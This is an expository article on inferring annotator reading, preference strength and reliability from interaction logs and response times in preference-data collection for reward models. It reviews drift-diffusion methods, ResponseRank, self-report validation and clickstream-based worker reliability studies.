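One item in PreferRead illustrates why dwell time doesn't measure liking. A person had asked what to mix into beef patties, and one response claimed that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. An annotator lingered over that claim, probably out of surprise, but still chose the response.

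Reading times also depend on the reader, the purpose of reading, and the layout. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) cites earlier findings that eye movements differ between native and non-native speakers, and between people reading for comprehension and people looking for specific information. Chang and colleagues found that people read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one, so an analyst who compares dwell times without accounting for position could mistake this difference for a preference.

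Researchers can test whether looking at a response causes annotators to prefer it by controlling exposure. They could keep one response, chosen at random, on the screen for an extra ten seconds and see whether it wins more often. If it does, the extra exposure made the difference. With text, though, the annotator may have used the time to find a real strength or mistake, rather than coming to like the response just by looking at it.

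### What a log can establish

A log is at its strongest when it shows that an annotator *couldn't* have read something. In the rice example, the last 40% of B never came onto the screen, so the annotator can't have read it there before choosing. Claims about what they did read, or what they were thinking, need further assumptions:

| Claim about the rice annotator | What one has to assume |
|---|---|
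| The last 40% of B never came into view | Only that the log is complete |
| They chose without knowing that B made a false claim about reheating | They had not seen the text anywhere else |
| They read the first 60% of B | They looked at the text while it was on the screen |
| They went back to A to compare it with B | The pointer followed their attention |
| They were unsure which response was better | They went back because of doubt, not ordinary care |
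| They preferred B because they spent longer on it | More time on B makes people prefer it, which needs an experiment |

Researchers should base claims about unread text on the raw events, before applying any minimum reading time. PreferRead counts a word as skipped if someone uncovered it for 150 milliseconds, although they may well have read it. If they never uncovered the word, that is much better evidence that they didn't read it, since the blur would have kept them from doing so.

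## Response time as a measure of preference strength

Besides the reading path, an interaction log contains the response time, measured from when the two responses appear to when the annotator clicks on one. Almost any interface can record it without giving annotators more work. Some researchers hope to use it to measure how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response, which the preference label does not record.

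Someone who loves coffee and hates tea chooses between them at once, while someone who likes both has to think. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop that recommends one product at a time. Customers skip nearly everything, so the skips alone don't show which products they disliked and which they almost bought. Response times can show the difference if customers skip products they dislike at once and hesitate over those they almost buy.

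Data on preference strength would also help a reward model predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared. If an annotator strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they would probably prefer B to C.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model formalizes this idea by treating a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for the first option moves the total up and evidence for the second moves it down, with random noise throughout. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches an upper boundary, a, and the second if it reaches a lower boundary, −a. The decision time is the time the total takes to reach either boundary.

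The average rate at which the total rises is the drift, v. It represents how much more the person values the first option than the second, so a strong preference usually carries the total to a boundary quickly. The boundary a represents caution. A cautious person needs more evidence, so they take longer and choose against their own preference less often. With one unit of noise, the formulas are:

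P(choose the first option) = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av), or a² if v = 0

Here tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula, with 2av as the difference in scores.

Li and colleagues combine the two formulas. Count each choice of the first option as +1 and each choice of the second as −1. The mean choice is then P − (1 − P), which works out to tanh(av). Dividing by the mean time cancels the tanh:

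mean choice / mean decision time = tanh(av) / [(a/v) tanh(av)] = v/a

The same result follows from the total's final value. This value is either +a or −a, so its average is a times the mean choice. The noise averages out to zero, so the average is also v times the mean decision time. Setting the two equal shows that the mean choice divided by the mean decision time is v/a.

With a = 1, the ratio recovers the drift exactly:

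| Drift (v) | Probability of choosing the first option | Mean choice | Mean decision time (seconds) | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |

The preference in the last row is twice as strong as the one above it, but the two are hard to tell apart from the choices. In 20 choices, we would expect about one exception at a drift of 1.5 and probably none at 3. The mean response time, however, falls by nearly half. Doubling the drift again to 6 would barely change the choices but halve the time to 0.17 seconds.

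Response times are less useful for weak preferences. As drift increases from 0 to 0.5, the mean time falls only from 1.00 to 0.92 seconds, while the choice probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Li and colleagues also found in simulations that response times added little when preferences were weak and helped most when they were strong.

The ratio is v/a, so it also depends on caution. Suppose two people have the same drift of 1.5, but one has boundaries at ±1 and the other at ±2. Their mean times are 0.60 and 1.33 seconds, and their ratios are 1.5 and 0.75. The more cautious person seems to have half as strong a preference, although the two value the options identically. Comparing times only within each person avoids this mistake if that person's caution stays the same.

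### Adding the time it takes to read

The formulas cover only the time spent deciding. Psychologists call the rest of the response time non-decision time, and Li and colleagues treat it as a known constant. That may be reasonable for someone choosing between two snacks, but an annotator has to read two responses, which takes longer for some pairs than others. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, acknowledge that in language tasks the non-decision time may depend on the text.

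If reading takes 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the mean response times for the three drifts become 40.92, 40.60 and 40.33 seconds. The weakest and strongest preferences are still 0.59 seconds apart, but this is now only about 6% of a standard deviation. In a random pair with one choice of each kind, the strong preference would be faster about 52% of the time. A study would need about 4,500 choices of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with roughly 15 if response times included no reading.

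Subtracting the average of 40 seconds corrects the mean response times but doesn't reduce their spread. Leaving the 40 seconds in distorts the ratio of mean choice to mean response time. For drifts of 1.5 and 3, the ratio is 0.022 and 0.025, so a preference twice as strong looks only 11% stronger. The ratio is then roughly the mean choice divided by 40, so it saturates just as the choices do. Li and colleagues found that using the whole response time instead of the decision time made little difference in their simulations, presumably because the non-decision times there were short.

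In this example, deciding takes about a second. If annotators deliberate for longer, the difference in response times is easier to detect. Moving the boundaries to ±3 and dividing the drifts by three leaves the choice probabilities the same but makes every decision nine times as long. The gap in response time between the weakest and strongest preferences grows to 5.3 seconds, and about 70 choices of each kind would be enough to detect it.

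Reading and deciding are also probably not separate stages. An annotator can start to favour a response after one sentence, and the annotators in PreferRead seem to have often stopped reading the worse response closely. In the basic model, evidence arrives at a constant average rate, but a response can look good for three paragraphs and have a serious mistake in the fourth.

### Turning times into scores

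Li and colleagues' method requires several answers to the same question. Suppose someone sees one pair four times, chooses the first option three times and the second once, and takes 3.5 seconds in total. Each choice of the first option counts as +1 and each choice of the second as −1, so the choices sum to 2 and the estimated strength is 2/3.5, or 0.57. The method then uses linear regression to find the attribute weights that best explain these estimates across many pairs.

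Preference datasets usually have too few labels per pair for such averages, and many have only one. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train a model to predict how long people take, on average, over a given pair. The simplest way to use the prediction would be to find the score difference r that minimises (choice − r × predicted time)². But if the predicted time is 10% too long, r comes out 9% too low. They propose a different loss:

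[choice − (actual time − predicted time) × r₀ − r × predicted time]²

Here r₀ is a rough first estimate of the score difference, and it can come from the choices alone. Suppose the true difference is 1.5, the predicted time is 10% too long, and r₀ is 20% too low, at 1.2. On average, the simple loss gives an estimate of 1.36 and the new one gives 1.47. The new loss does better because its remaining error depends on the product of these two errors, which is small when both are small. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

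The new loss corrects for a poor prediction of the average time, but it can't remove the noise from reading. In the 40-second example, actual times would differ from even a perfect prediction by about 10 seconds. Multiplying that difference by an r₀ of 1.2 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 12 to a choice that is either +1 or −1.

Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. They suppose only that, within a group of comparable choices, the faster ones tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method sorts one annotator's choices by time and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. For two choices, it tries to make this probability as high as possible:

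P(order) = e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1)

In this formula, s₁ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's for the faster choice, and s₂ is the same difference for the slower choice. The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. If the gap is 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower, the probability is 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22, so training pushes the scores towards a larger gap for the faster choice. With only one choice in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

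Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to help predict a new person's choices. They show a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, a few of the person's earlier choices and response times, and it predicts the next choice without further training. They argue that choices alone aren't enough to do this for every new person, even with unlimited examples. However, their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network, so it identifies a weakness of that network and doesn't show that the choices lack the information needed. Choice probabilities depend on preference strength, so ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's attribute weights from enough varied choices.

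### Simulated times and recorded times

The four papers tested these methods on rather different kinds of data:

| Experiment | Source of the times | Long texts? | Did another signal replace time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, artificial problems | Simulation | No | No |
| Li and colleagues, three datasets of human choices | Simulation, using models fitted to recorded choices and times | No | No |
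| Sawarni and colleagues, artificial problems and AI-generated images | Simulation | No | No |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, artificial problems | Simulation | No | No |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, MultiPref ordered by time | People, timed over the whole annotation | Yes | No |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, MultiPref ordered by other signals | No times used | Yes | Yes, agreement or stated strength |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, simulated robots and driving | No times used | No | Yes, the difference in simulated reward |
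| Sun and colleagues, artificial problems | Simulation | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues, food choices | People | No | No |

The results with simulated response times are mostly good. In Kaufmann and colleagues' artificial problems, their method performed as well as a choice-only model while using 61% to 83% as much data. Sawarni and colleagues took pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a large set of AI-generated images, and simulated people whose true preferences were the scores of an existing model. Their loss function recovered those scores more accurately than learning from choices alone.

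But the simulated people behaved largely as the methods assume, taking less time over stronger preferences and spending little or no time on reading. Kaufmann and colleagues allowed 0.3 seconds of non-decision time in their drift-diffusion simulation. Even there, using times raised accuracy only from 76.3% to 77.7%, compared with a rise from 77.7% to 82.1% when the times had no noise. When they ignored the differences in speed between simulated annotators, accuracy in the drift-diffusion simulation fell to 69.9%, which is worse than using no times at all. (The paper's text describes this version as slightly above the baseline, but its tables put it below the choice-only model.)

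The best evidence from recorded times comes from Sun and colleagues' reanalysis of an earlier experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. Sun and colleagues treated a few of these people as new and trained the network on the rest. With 16 example choices from the new people, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 60.5%.

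This suggests that real response times can be informative when people compare a few familiar items. But adding times also changed what the network was trained to predict, from the choice to the choice divided by the time. A run with shuffled times would show how much of the gain came from the times. In the artificial problems, the same change improved predictions for new kinds of people but worsened them for familiar kinds, lowering the one-layer network's accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8%.

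### The test on long texts

The MultiPref experiment is the only one of these that used recorded times for long texts. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair and ordered the choices in several ways. They then scored the models on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, averaging over 30 runs:

| What determined the order | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
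| No order, choices only | 52.6 |
| Chance | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6 |

Ordering by response time was no better than ordering at random, and both were worse than ignoring preference strength. On held-out MultiPref pairs, the models using the two orderings again had nearly the same accuracy, 72.4% for response time and 72.2% for random.

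The 3.0-point improvement the paper reports for language models therefore came from agreement, despite the method's name. With agreement, the method also matched the choice-only model using about 30% fewer pairs. But calculating agreement took four annotations per pair, so the method didn't reduce the number of labels needed. Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether a choice-only model would benefit as much from the extra annotations. When they used agreement to set its target probabilities, it gained only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

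Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response time may have failed because of how MultiPref recorded it. The recorded time covered the entire annotation, including rating the strength of the preference, judging particular qualities and justifying the answers. An annotator with a strong preference might choose at once and then spend two minutes explaining the choice. The result is therefore good evidence against total annotation time, but weaker evidence against time to the first click.

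### Why a slow choice need not be a close one

Even if close options slow annotators down, a slow choice doesn't show that the options were close, because other things can also slow a choice. Inferring one particular cause from an effect that has several possible causes is called reverse inference.

Suppose that 30 of an annotator's 100 choices are close and 70 are clear. The annotator is slow on 60% of the close choices and, because of long texts or interruptions, on 30% of the clear ones. That makes 18 slow choices that were close and 21 that were clear, so most of the slow choices were clear even though the annotator was twice as likely to be slow on a close one.

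Each possible cause calls for a different check, and none of the checks is complete:

| Why the choice was slow | How to check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The options were close | Show the pair again, or to other annotators | Other annotators may differ in taste |
| The text was long | Compare pairs of similar length | Annotators skip text, and some texts are harder than others |
| The annotator was careful | Look for re-reading in the log | Undecided annotators also re-read |
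| The annotator was distracted | Look for gaps with no activity | Thinking can leave the same gap |
| The annotator reads slowly | Compare each annotator with themselves | Speed changes with practice, tiredness and subject |

Care is a particular problem because it can reverse the expected pattern. An annotator might spend a minute checking B's claim about reheating rice, find it false, and choose A with complete confidence. The response is slow because of the same check that made the preference strong.

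Fast choices are ambiguous too. An annotator may click quickly because one response is obviously better or because they haven't read either. A method that treats speed as a sign of strong preference would assign larger score gaps to careless clicks. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is one reason that ordering all annotators' choices together by response time did worse than random order on the held-out MultiPref pairs.

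The annotator in the rice example took 48 seconds, and 160 words of the two responses came into view. At 250 words a minute, reading them once would take about 38 seconds, leaving about 10 for the prompt and the decision. At 200 words a minute, reading them once would take all 48 seconds. The estimated decision time therefore depends almost entirely on the annotator's reading speed, which nobody measured.

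### Correcting for the annotator and the length

Kaufmann and colleagues tried to remove the two most obvious causes. They compared each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times, and only for texts of similar length, which they sorted into eight groups. To see what the corrections achieved, they correlated time with agreement among the annotators, which they used as a stand-in for true preference strength:

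| Comparison | Correlation between time and agreement |
|---|---|
| All choices together | −0.05 |
| Within each annotator | −0.08 |
| Within each annotator and length group | −0.05 |

The negative correlations fit the theory, since faster choices went with more agreement, but they are tiny. Even at −0.08, the faster of two choices would have more agreement only about 53% of the time, ignoring ties.

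Correcting for differences between annotators helped a little, but correcting for text length undid the gain. Within annotators, response time correlated much more strongly with length (0.47) than with agreement, and longer texts also produced slightly less agreement. Part of the small link between time and agreement was therefore due to length, and comparing only texts of similar length removed that part. If people do have weaker preferences between longer responses, this correction removes some of the evidence of preference strength along with the effect of reading time.

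Finer length groups also leave fewer choices to compare. Without grouping, 2% of choices had no partner to rank against. With 32 groups, 42% had none, and the method could use those only as ordinary labels.

Length also doesn't fully account for reading time, since a correlation of 0.47 means that it explains only about a fifth of the variation within an annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues note that annotators may skim or skip parts of longer texts, so a log of the words that came into view would probably give a better correction than a word count.

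Agreement between annotators is an imperfect measure of preference strength, because an annotator can strongly prefer a response that the other three reject. This may have made the correlations look too weak. A fairer test would stop timing when the annotator picks A or B, ask all other questions afterwards, and show each annotator some of the same pairs again a few days later. If annotators most often repeated the choices they had made quickly, even among pairs of similar length, response time would be tracking the strength of each annotator's own preferences.

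## Checking an annotator's report against the log

When an annotator says "I read both, and B was more accurate," the log can test the first claim much better than the second.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: "I read both" | The pointer or gaze passed over nearly all of both responses | Part of a response never came into view | Whether they took in what they looked at |
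| Order: "I decided early" | They opened little new text after the first few seconds | They selected A, then switched to B just before submitting | When they made up their mind, since they may have read on to check |
| Criterion: "Accuracy mattered most" | They stopped at a doubtful claim and looked it up | They never saw the passages where the responses differ in accuracy | Whether accuracy outweighed length |
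| Feeling: "I was torn" | They went back and forth several times | They clicked within two seconds | Whether they felt doubt or were just being thorough |

Only the evidence against "I read both" is close to conclusive. An annotator who looked up a claim may still have chosen a response for its length. Researchers could test "I decided early" better by asking for a provisional choice halfway through, but annotators might then stick to that choice because they had made it.

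### The rice example in numbers

Suppose the annotator in the rice example also says that they read both responses in full. Before looking at the log, we give this odds of 3 to 1. The log then shows that the last 40% of B never came into view. If the annotator did read everything, such a log has a probability of 0.05, because software sometimes loses a scroll event. If they didn't, the probability is 0.8. It is below 1 because people sometimes scroll past text without reading it. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

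3/1 × 0.05/0.8 = 3/16

The probability that they read everything falls from 75% to about 16%.

The log nearly rules out that the annotator read all of B, but it hardly affects the claim that they chose B for its accuracy. Suppose the only alternative is that they chose it for its length, and that the two explanations are equally likely before we see the log. An annotator who cared about accuracy might have stopped reading once the first 60% of B had convinced them, and one who liked long answers could see that B was longer without reaching the end. If the log has a probability of 0.30 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, the probability that they chose B for its accuracy falls only from 50% to 45%.

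The first result depends heavily on how reliable the log is. If the log showed a gap like this 20% of the time when annotators had read every word, the odds would fall only to 3 to 4. A project can measure that rate by having testers read every word and counting how often the log shows a gap. The short response time adds less evidence of incomplete reading than it would without the gap, because anyone who skips 80 words will finish sooner.

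### Comparing reports with eye movements

Guan and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2006 with people using software. According to *Reliability of Self-Reported Awareness Measures Based on Eye Tracking*, participants did simple and complex tasks, then watched a replay of their screen and clicks while describing what they had been doing. The researchers checked whether participants had looked at the parts of the screen they mentioned. They usually had, so there was little sign that they made things up. But 47% of the time, participants didn't mention something they had looked at.

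They may have forgotten it or not thought it worth mentioning. If annotators leave things out at the same rate, someone who saw the sentence about reheating rice will fail to mention it 47% of the time. An annotator who never saw it certainly won't mention it. Silence is therefore weak evidence that an annotator missed the sentence, since it only about doubles the odds.

The low rate of invention is only limited evidence that annotators' reports are accurate. The replay showed people where they had clicked, so they could describe it without remembering much. The comparison also checked only their reports of where they had looked. An annotator can correctly remember looking at a passage and still have chosen for some other reason.

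Without a replay, people seem to do worse. The same article cites a study by Johansen and Hansen, who asked participants to repeat their eye movements over a web page straight after using it. Participants were correct about 70% of the time. They recalled looking at photographs and text about 75% of the time, but a logo only 34%.

The article's own experiments tested direct questions about what people had noticed. Eighty people saw 20 well-known homepages for seven seconds each, and an eye tracker recorded half of the people. Each page was then shown again with two parts outlined in red, and 40 participants said whether they had noticed each part. Those with eye-tracking data had looked at a part for an average of 510 milliseconds when they answered with a definite yes, and about 200 milliseconds when they answered with a definite no. The answers are therefore informative, but a "no" doesn't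 show that someone never looked.

Seven of the 40 outlined parts had replaced the original content, and only a few people remarked on a change. This technique is useful in annotation studies because anyone who claims to have noticed something that was never on the page must be mistaken.

These experiments did not show that people report more carefully when they know about the log. One set of people claimed to have definitely noticed 48% of the parts when they knew they were being tracked and 42% when they weren't. The other 40 people rated how long they had looked at each part, and the tracked group claimed long looks slightly less often, at 17% compared with 21%. Neither difference was significant, and with 20 people in each group the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

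### Does showing people their gaze help?

Replaying people's eye movements might remind them where they looked. In *Eye Tracking in Retrospective Think-Aloud Usability Testing*, 24 people used two charity websites and then described what they had done, once with a plain video of the screen and once with their gaze drawn on it. On one site, 45% of the 78 usability problems came up only with the gaze replay and 27% only with the plain video. The split was similar on the other site. The gaze replay helped people remember what they had been looking at, but it could also distract them, and they fell silent for longer than with the plain video.

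This doesn't show that gaze makes reports more truthful. The researchers also found problems by watching the recordings themselves, so some of the extra ones may not have come from anyone's memory. According to the same article, an earlier study by Elling and colleagues (2011) found no difference between the two kinds of replay in the number or type of problems. Olsen and colleagues (2010) found that people who saw their gaze produced almost twice as many words but revealed nearly the same number of problems as those who saw a plain video. The extra words could reflect more memories or just more commentary on the moving dot that showed their gaze.

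Cooke (2010) doubted that reports were worth having, arguing that researchers could learn from eye movements most of what people said while thinking aloud. Elling and colleagues repeated that study in 2012 and disagreed with Cooke about how much eye tracking and speech overlap. Cooke's complaint still has some force for annotators, because the claims that a log can confirm are mostly about facts the log already contains.

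A false claim to have read everything casts doubt on the reasons an annotator gives for a label, but a true one is much weaker evidence in their favor. The shoppers in the stockings experiment could presumably have said which pairs they had handled, and that wouldn't have made them right about why they picked the last one.

### Comparing explanations with what predicts the choice

To test a claim about criteria, one has to know which qualities went with the annotator's choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, find such qualities without deciding in advance what to look for. They convert each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expresses the difference using 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model looks at examples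 and gives each feature a description, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature counts:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. β is the feature's attribute weight, averaged over everyone in the dataset. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's predicted win rate by 48 percentage points, with length held constant.

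Movva and colleagues compare their features with annotators' written rationales. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and a language model checked 5,000 of these explanations against the four features that applied to the pair. It found at least one match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when it checked against four features that didn't apply.

This is decent evidence that the features describe things people notice, but not that the explanations are true. Movva and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. They were checking the features, and were surprised that the match was so high. The four features were the ones on which the responses differed, whether or not they had affected the choice. An annotator who picked at random, reread the responses and made up a reason would probably mention one of those differences too. The comparison also ignored direction, so an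 annotator's praise for the discussion of AI counted as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

A better test would compare annotators with one another. Movva and colleagues estimate that most annotators in Community Alignment strongly prefer lists to paragraphs, but that 18% prefer paragraphs. If written rationales reflect what sways annotators, that 18% should praise paragraphs more often than the others do.

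Even a correct weight can be a poor guide to an annotator's reason. In the same dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues concluded that annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice rather than environmentalism. In one example, a person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the response began by saying that sustainability should come first. An annotator who wrote "it didn't answer the question" would have given the true reason, even though the regression linked the lower win rate to sustainability.

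The method can't test the rice annotator's reason. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical representations are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct.

### Editing the responses

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not have caused the choices. For instance, responses with lists may contain more practical detail, and annotators may prefer them for that detail. Researchers can separate the two by changing one feature and keeping everything else the same.

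To test the claim "accuracy mattered most", software could decide at random whether to replace a true sentence in response B with a false one of the same length. It would decide separately whether to pad B with a few sentences that add nothing. Suppose one annotator judges many pairs prepared this way, with these invented results:

| Edit to B | B's win rate without it | B's win rate with it | Change in log-odds |
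|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence | 70% | 50% | −0.85 |
| Padding | 55% | 65% | +0.42 |

The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which the Bradley–Terry formula adds up scores. On this scale, the false sentence counted about twice as much as the padding, so an annotator would be right to say that accuracy mattered most but wrong to add that length made no difference.

However, the comparison depends on the size of the edits, so they should be about as large as the differences in the project's ordinary pairs. If one edit introduced a trivial mistake and the other added three paragraphs of padding, almost any annotator would appear to care more about length.

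Testing one person takes many judgments. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% requires about 90 judgments with the false sentence and 90 without. The same 180 pairs can also test the padding, but detecting a ten-point difference requires nearly 400 judgments of each version. Smaller effects can realistically be measured only across a group.

An annotator may also care about accuracy but miss the mistake. Researchers can use the log to count only the pairs in which the edited sentence came into view. After the session, they can ask the annotator whether the sentence is true. Someone who knows it is false but kept choosing the response probably didn't give accuracy much weight.

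Asking annotators to highlight the words that support their choice is easier, but it doesn't show how they made it. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses one set of film reviews in which annotators were told whether each review was positive or negative and then marked the words that supported that label. They could therefore mark supporting words for a label they had not chosen.

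Brandl and Eberle test whether highlighted words affect a language model's decision by altering the text and checking whether the decision changes. This is easier with a model, which can judge both versions without remembering the first. An annotator may remember it, so each annotator should normally see only one version.

### A study to separate true reasons from rationalisation

One study could combine these checks. Each annotator would judge 100 pairs in silence, without knowing that anyone will ask for reasons later, and then judge 20 more and report on them. At a minute and a half per pair, this would take three hours, best split over several sessions. Software would insert false sentences and padding at random throughout and log what appears on screen.

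The annotators explain 10 of the last 20 choices immediately and the other 10 the next day. On both days they see only the prompt, not the responses, and say what they remember. Some questions ask whether they noticed a passage that was in neither response, to measure how readily they report false memories.

For Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, each observer sees the 20 pairs one annotator reported on, along with the annotator's choices, and guesses the reasons for them. Unlike in the swapped-choice experiments, the annotator really made these choices.

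Researchers can show that some of an annotator's reasons are false. For example, an annotator might cite a passage that never appeared on their screen, or call B more accurate when the two responses are identical apart from padding. A reason that passes these checks may still be false.

For the remaining reasons, researchers would estimate each annotator's weights from the 100 silent pairs and check whether the annotators who cite accuracy most often also penalize false sentences most. If they used the reported pairs instead, an annotator who happened to pick the correct response, noticed the other's mistake only afterwards and then cited accuracy would seem to have reported the real reason for the choice.

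| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Immediate reports match the weights better than observers' guesses, but next-day reports don't | Annotators remember for a while what swayed them |
| Reports on both days match better than the guesses | Annotators know their own general priorities, whether or not they remember the choice |
| Reports match the weights, but no better than the guesses | The reports are accurate, but an outsider could infer as much from the choices |
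| Reports don't match the weights on either day | Annotators are rationalising, or the planted differences swayed them unnoticed |

The last result would be ambiguous for annotators who had no stable preferences to report. The study should therefore show each annotator some of the silent pairs again a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a person's consistency helps show how strong their preferences are.

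The estimated weights would still be rough after 100 pairs, which would make the reports look less accurate than they are. If this noise reduced a true correlation of 0.5 between reports and weights to 0.3, the study would need about 85 annotators for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. Showing that annotators did better than observers would take more annotators, because the difference between the two correlations would probably be smaller than 0.3.

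## Predicting annotator reliability from interaction logs

A large annotation project can log everyone's work and use the logs to estimate how far to trust each label, even though it can't plant false sentences in every pair or compare every annotator's report with a log by hand. The estimate requires a rater model, which is a statistical model of how annotators produce labels. One kind uses the way an annotator worked to predict whether a label is correct.

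### From a log to a weighted vote

Software reduces each log to features such as total time and number of scrolls. Researchers then use items with known answers to fit a model that distinguishes logs of correct labels from logs of wrong ones. Given a new log, the model estimates the probability that the label is correct. An annotation project can use this estimate to weight votes or decide which items need another label.

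Suppose three annotators judge the rice pair. One scrolls through both responses and picks A, and the model estimates a 90% chance that this label is correct. The other two pick B without reaching the end of it, and the model estimates a 60% chance for each of their labels. If annotators make mistakes independently, each vote should be weighted by the log-odds of its probability of being correct. The weights are 2.20 for the first annotator and 0.41 for each of the others, so A wins by 2.20 to 0.81 and has an 80% chance of being the better response. B would win a simple majority vote, and would also win by 1.2 to 0.9 if each vote were weighted by its probability.

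The two annotators who picked B probably didn't make independent mistakes, since both missed the same false claim. If the second vote for B adds no information, A's chance rises to 86%.

The project decides when to buy more labels by setting a target for how likely the final label is to be correct. If the target is 80%, one label with a 90% chance of being correct is enough, but if each label has only a 60% chance, it takes four that agree.

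### Lazy and diligent workers

Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) called this approach task fingerprinting in *Instrumenting the Crowd*. They imagined two workers tagging an image. The lazy one scrolls straight to the text boxes and types two tags without pausing. The diligent one studies the image, types a tag, scrolls back to look again, and types the second. An employer who saw only the tags might not know which worker had taken care.

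They tested the idea with three jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. In one, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a few simple rules, predicted with 83.2% accuracy whether a worker had classified at least 80% of the words correctly. Predicting that every worker had met that threshold would have been right 63% of the time. However, the tree used the number of boxes the worker had clicked, which is close to grading the answers directly. A tree that used only scrolling, mouse movement and timing was 78.3% accurate.

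All 185 submissions came from 21 people, and the same person's work could appear in both the training and test data. The model may therefore have partly learned to recognise individuals.

In the job most like comparing two responses, which was reading a passage and answering questions about it, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of only 0.26, so the logs explained about 7% of the variation. A model trained on the reading job predicted accuracy on the noun job better (0.49) than a model trained on the noun job itself (0.33). Rzeszotarski and Kittur took this as evidence that fingerprints carry over between tasks, but with so few people, the difference may be due to chance.

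### Judging search results

Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*. They analysed 3,984 judgments in which 106 MTurk workers assessed whether a web page was relevant to a search topic. The workers' labels matched experts' earlier labels for the same pages about 66% of the time.

Besides totals such as clicks, pastes and time on the page, Goyal and colleagues counted short sequences of events, such as a click followed by a scroll and another click. Their main models were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a label was right:

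| Method | Workers may also appear in training | Only new workers |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "correct" | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Decision tree, totals | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| Random forest, totals | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| Random forest, sequences | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Each worker's past accuracy | 69.6% | Not possible |
| Past accuracy and sequences | 70.3% | Not possible |

Predictions from logs beat a constant guess by about three percentage points, and predictions from past accuracy did slightly better. The case for using logs is strongest for new workers, who have no past accuracy to go by. Goyal and colleagues' decision tree, modelled on the 2011 work, did worse than always guessing "correct".

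Weighting votes by the predicted probabilities and dropping the least trusted ones produced combined labels that were 72.0% accurate, compared with 64.9% for majority voting and 66.7% for a standard method that estimates each worker's accuracy from agreement with others. These gains are surprisingly large for such a weak predictor. Of the 2,294 combinations of page and topic, 1,170 had only one label, which no weighting can change. If the figures cover all the combinations, accuracy on the rest must have risen by about 14 points over majority voting. The 72.0% is also the best result from several cutoffs.

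Goyal and colleagues simulated collecting labels for each item one at a time and stopping once the predicted quality was high enough. This took 3,626 labels instead of 3,984, or 9% fewer, and accuracy was 67.4% instead of 66.2%. Every item needs at least one label, so they could have saved at most 1,690, and they saved about a fifth of that. Among the 94 items with four labels, however, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 64.5%.

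### Forecasters who copied the crowd

Logs can also reveal behaviour that an accuracy check would miss. Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, studied 547 MTurk workers who estimated the chances of geopolitical events. The site charted the average forecast, and a worker who copied that average would add no information but score about as well as the crowd.

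Matsui and colleagues grouped workers by their sequences of actions and pauses, without using their answers. One group of 104 people copied the chart exactly in 3.6% of their forecasts, compared with 2.5% to 2.8% in the other groups, but their accuracy scores were no worse.

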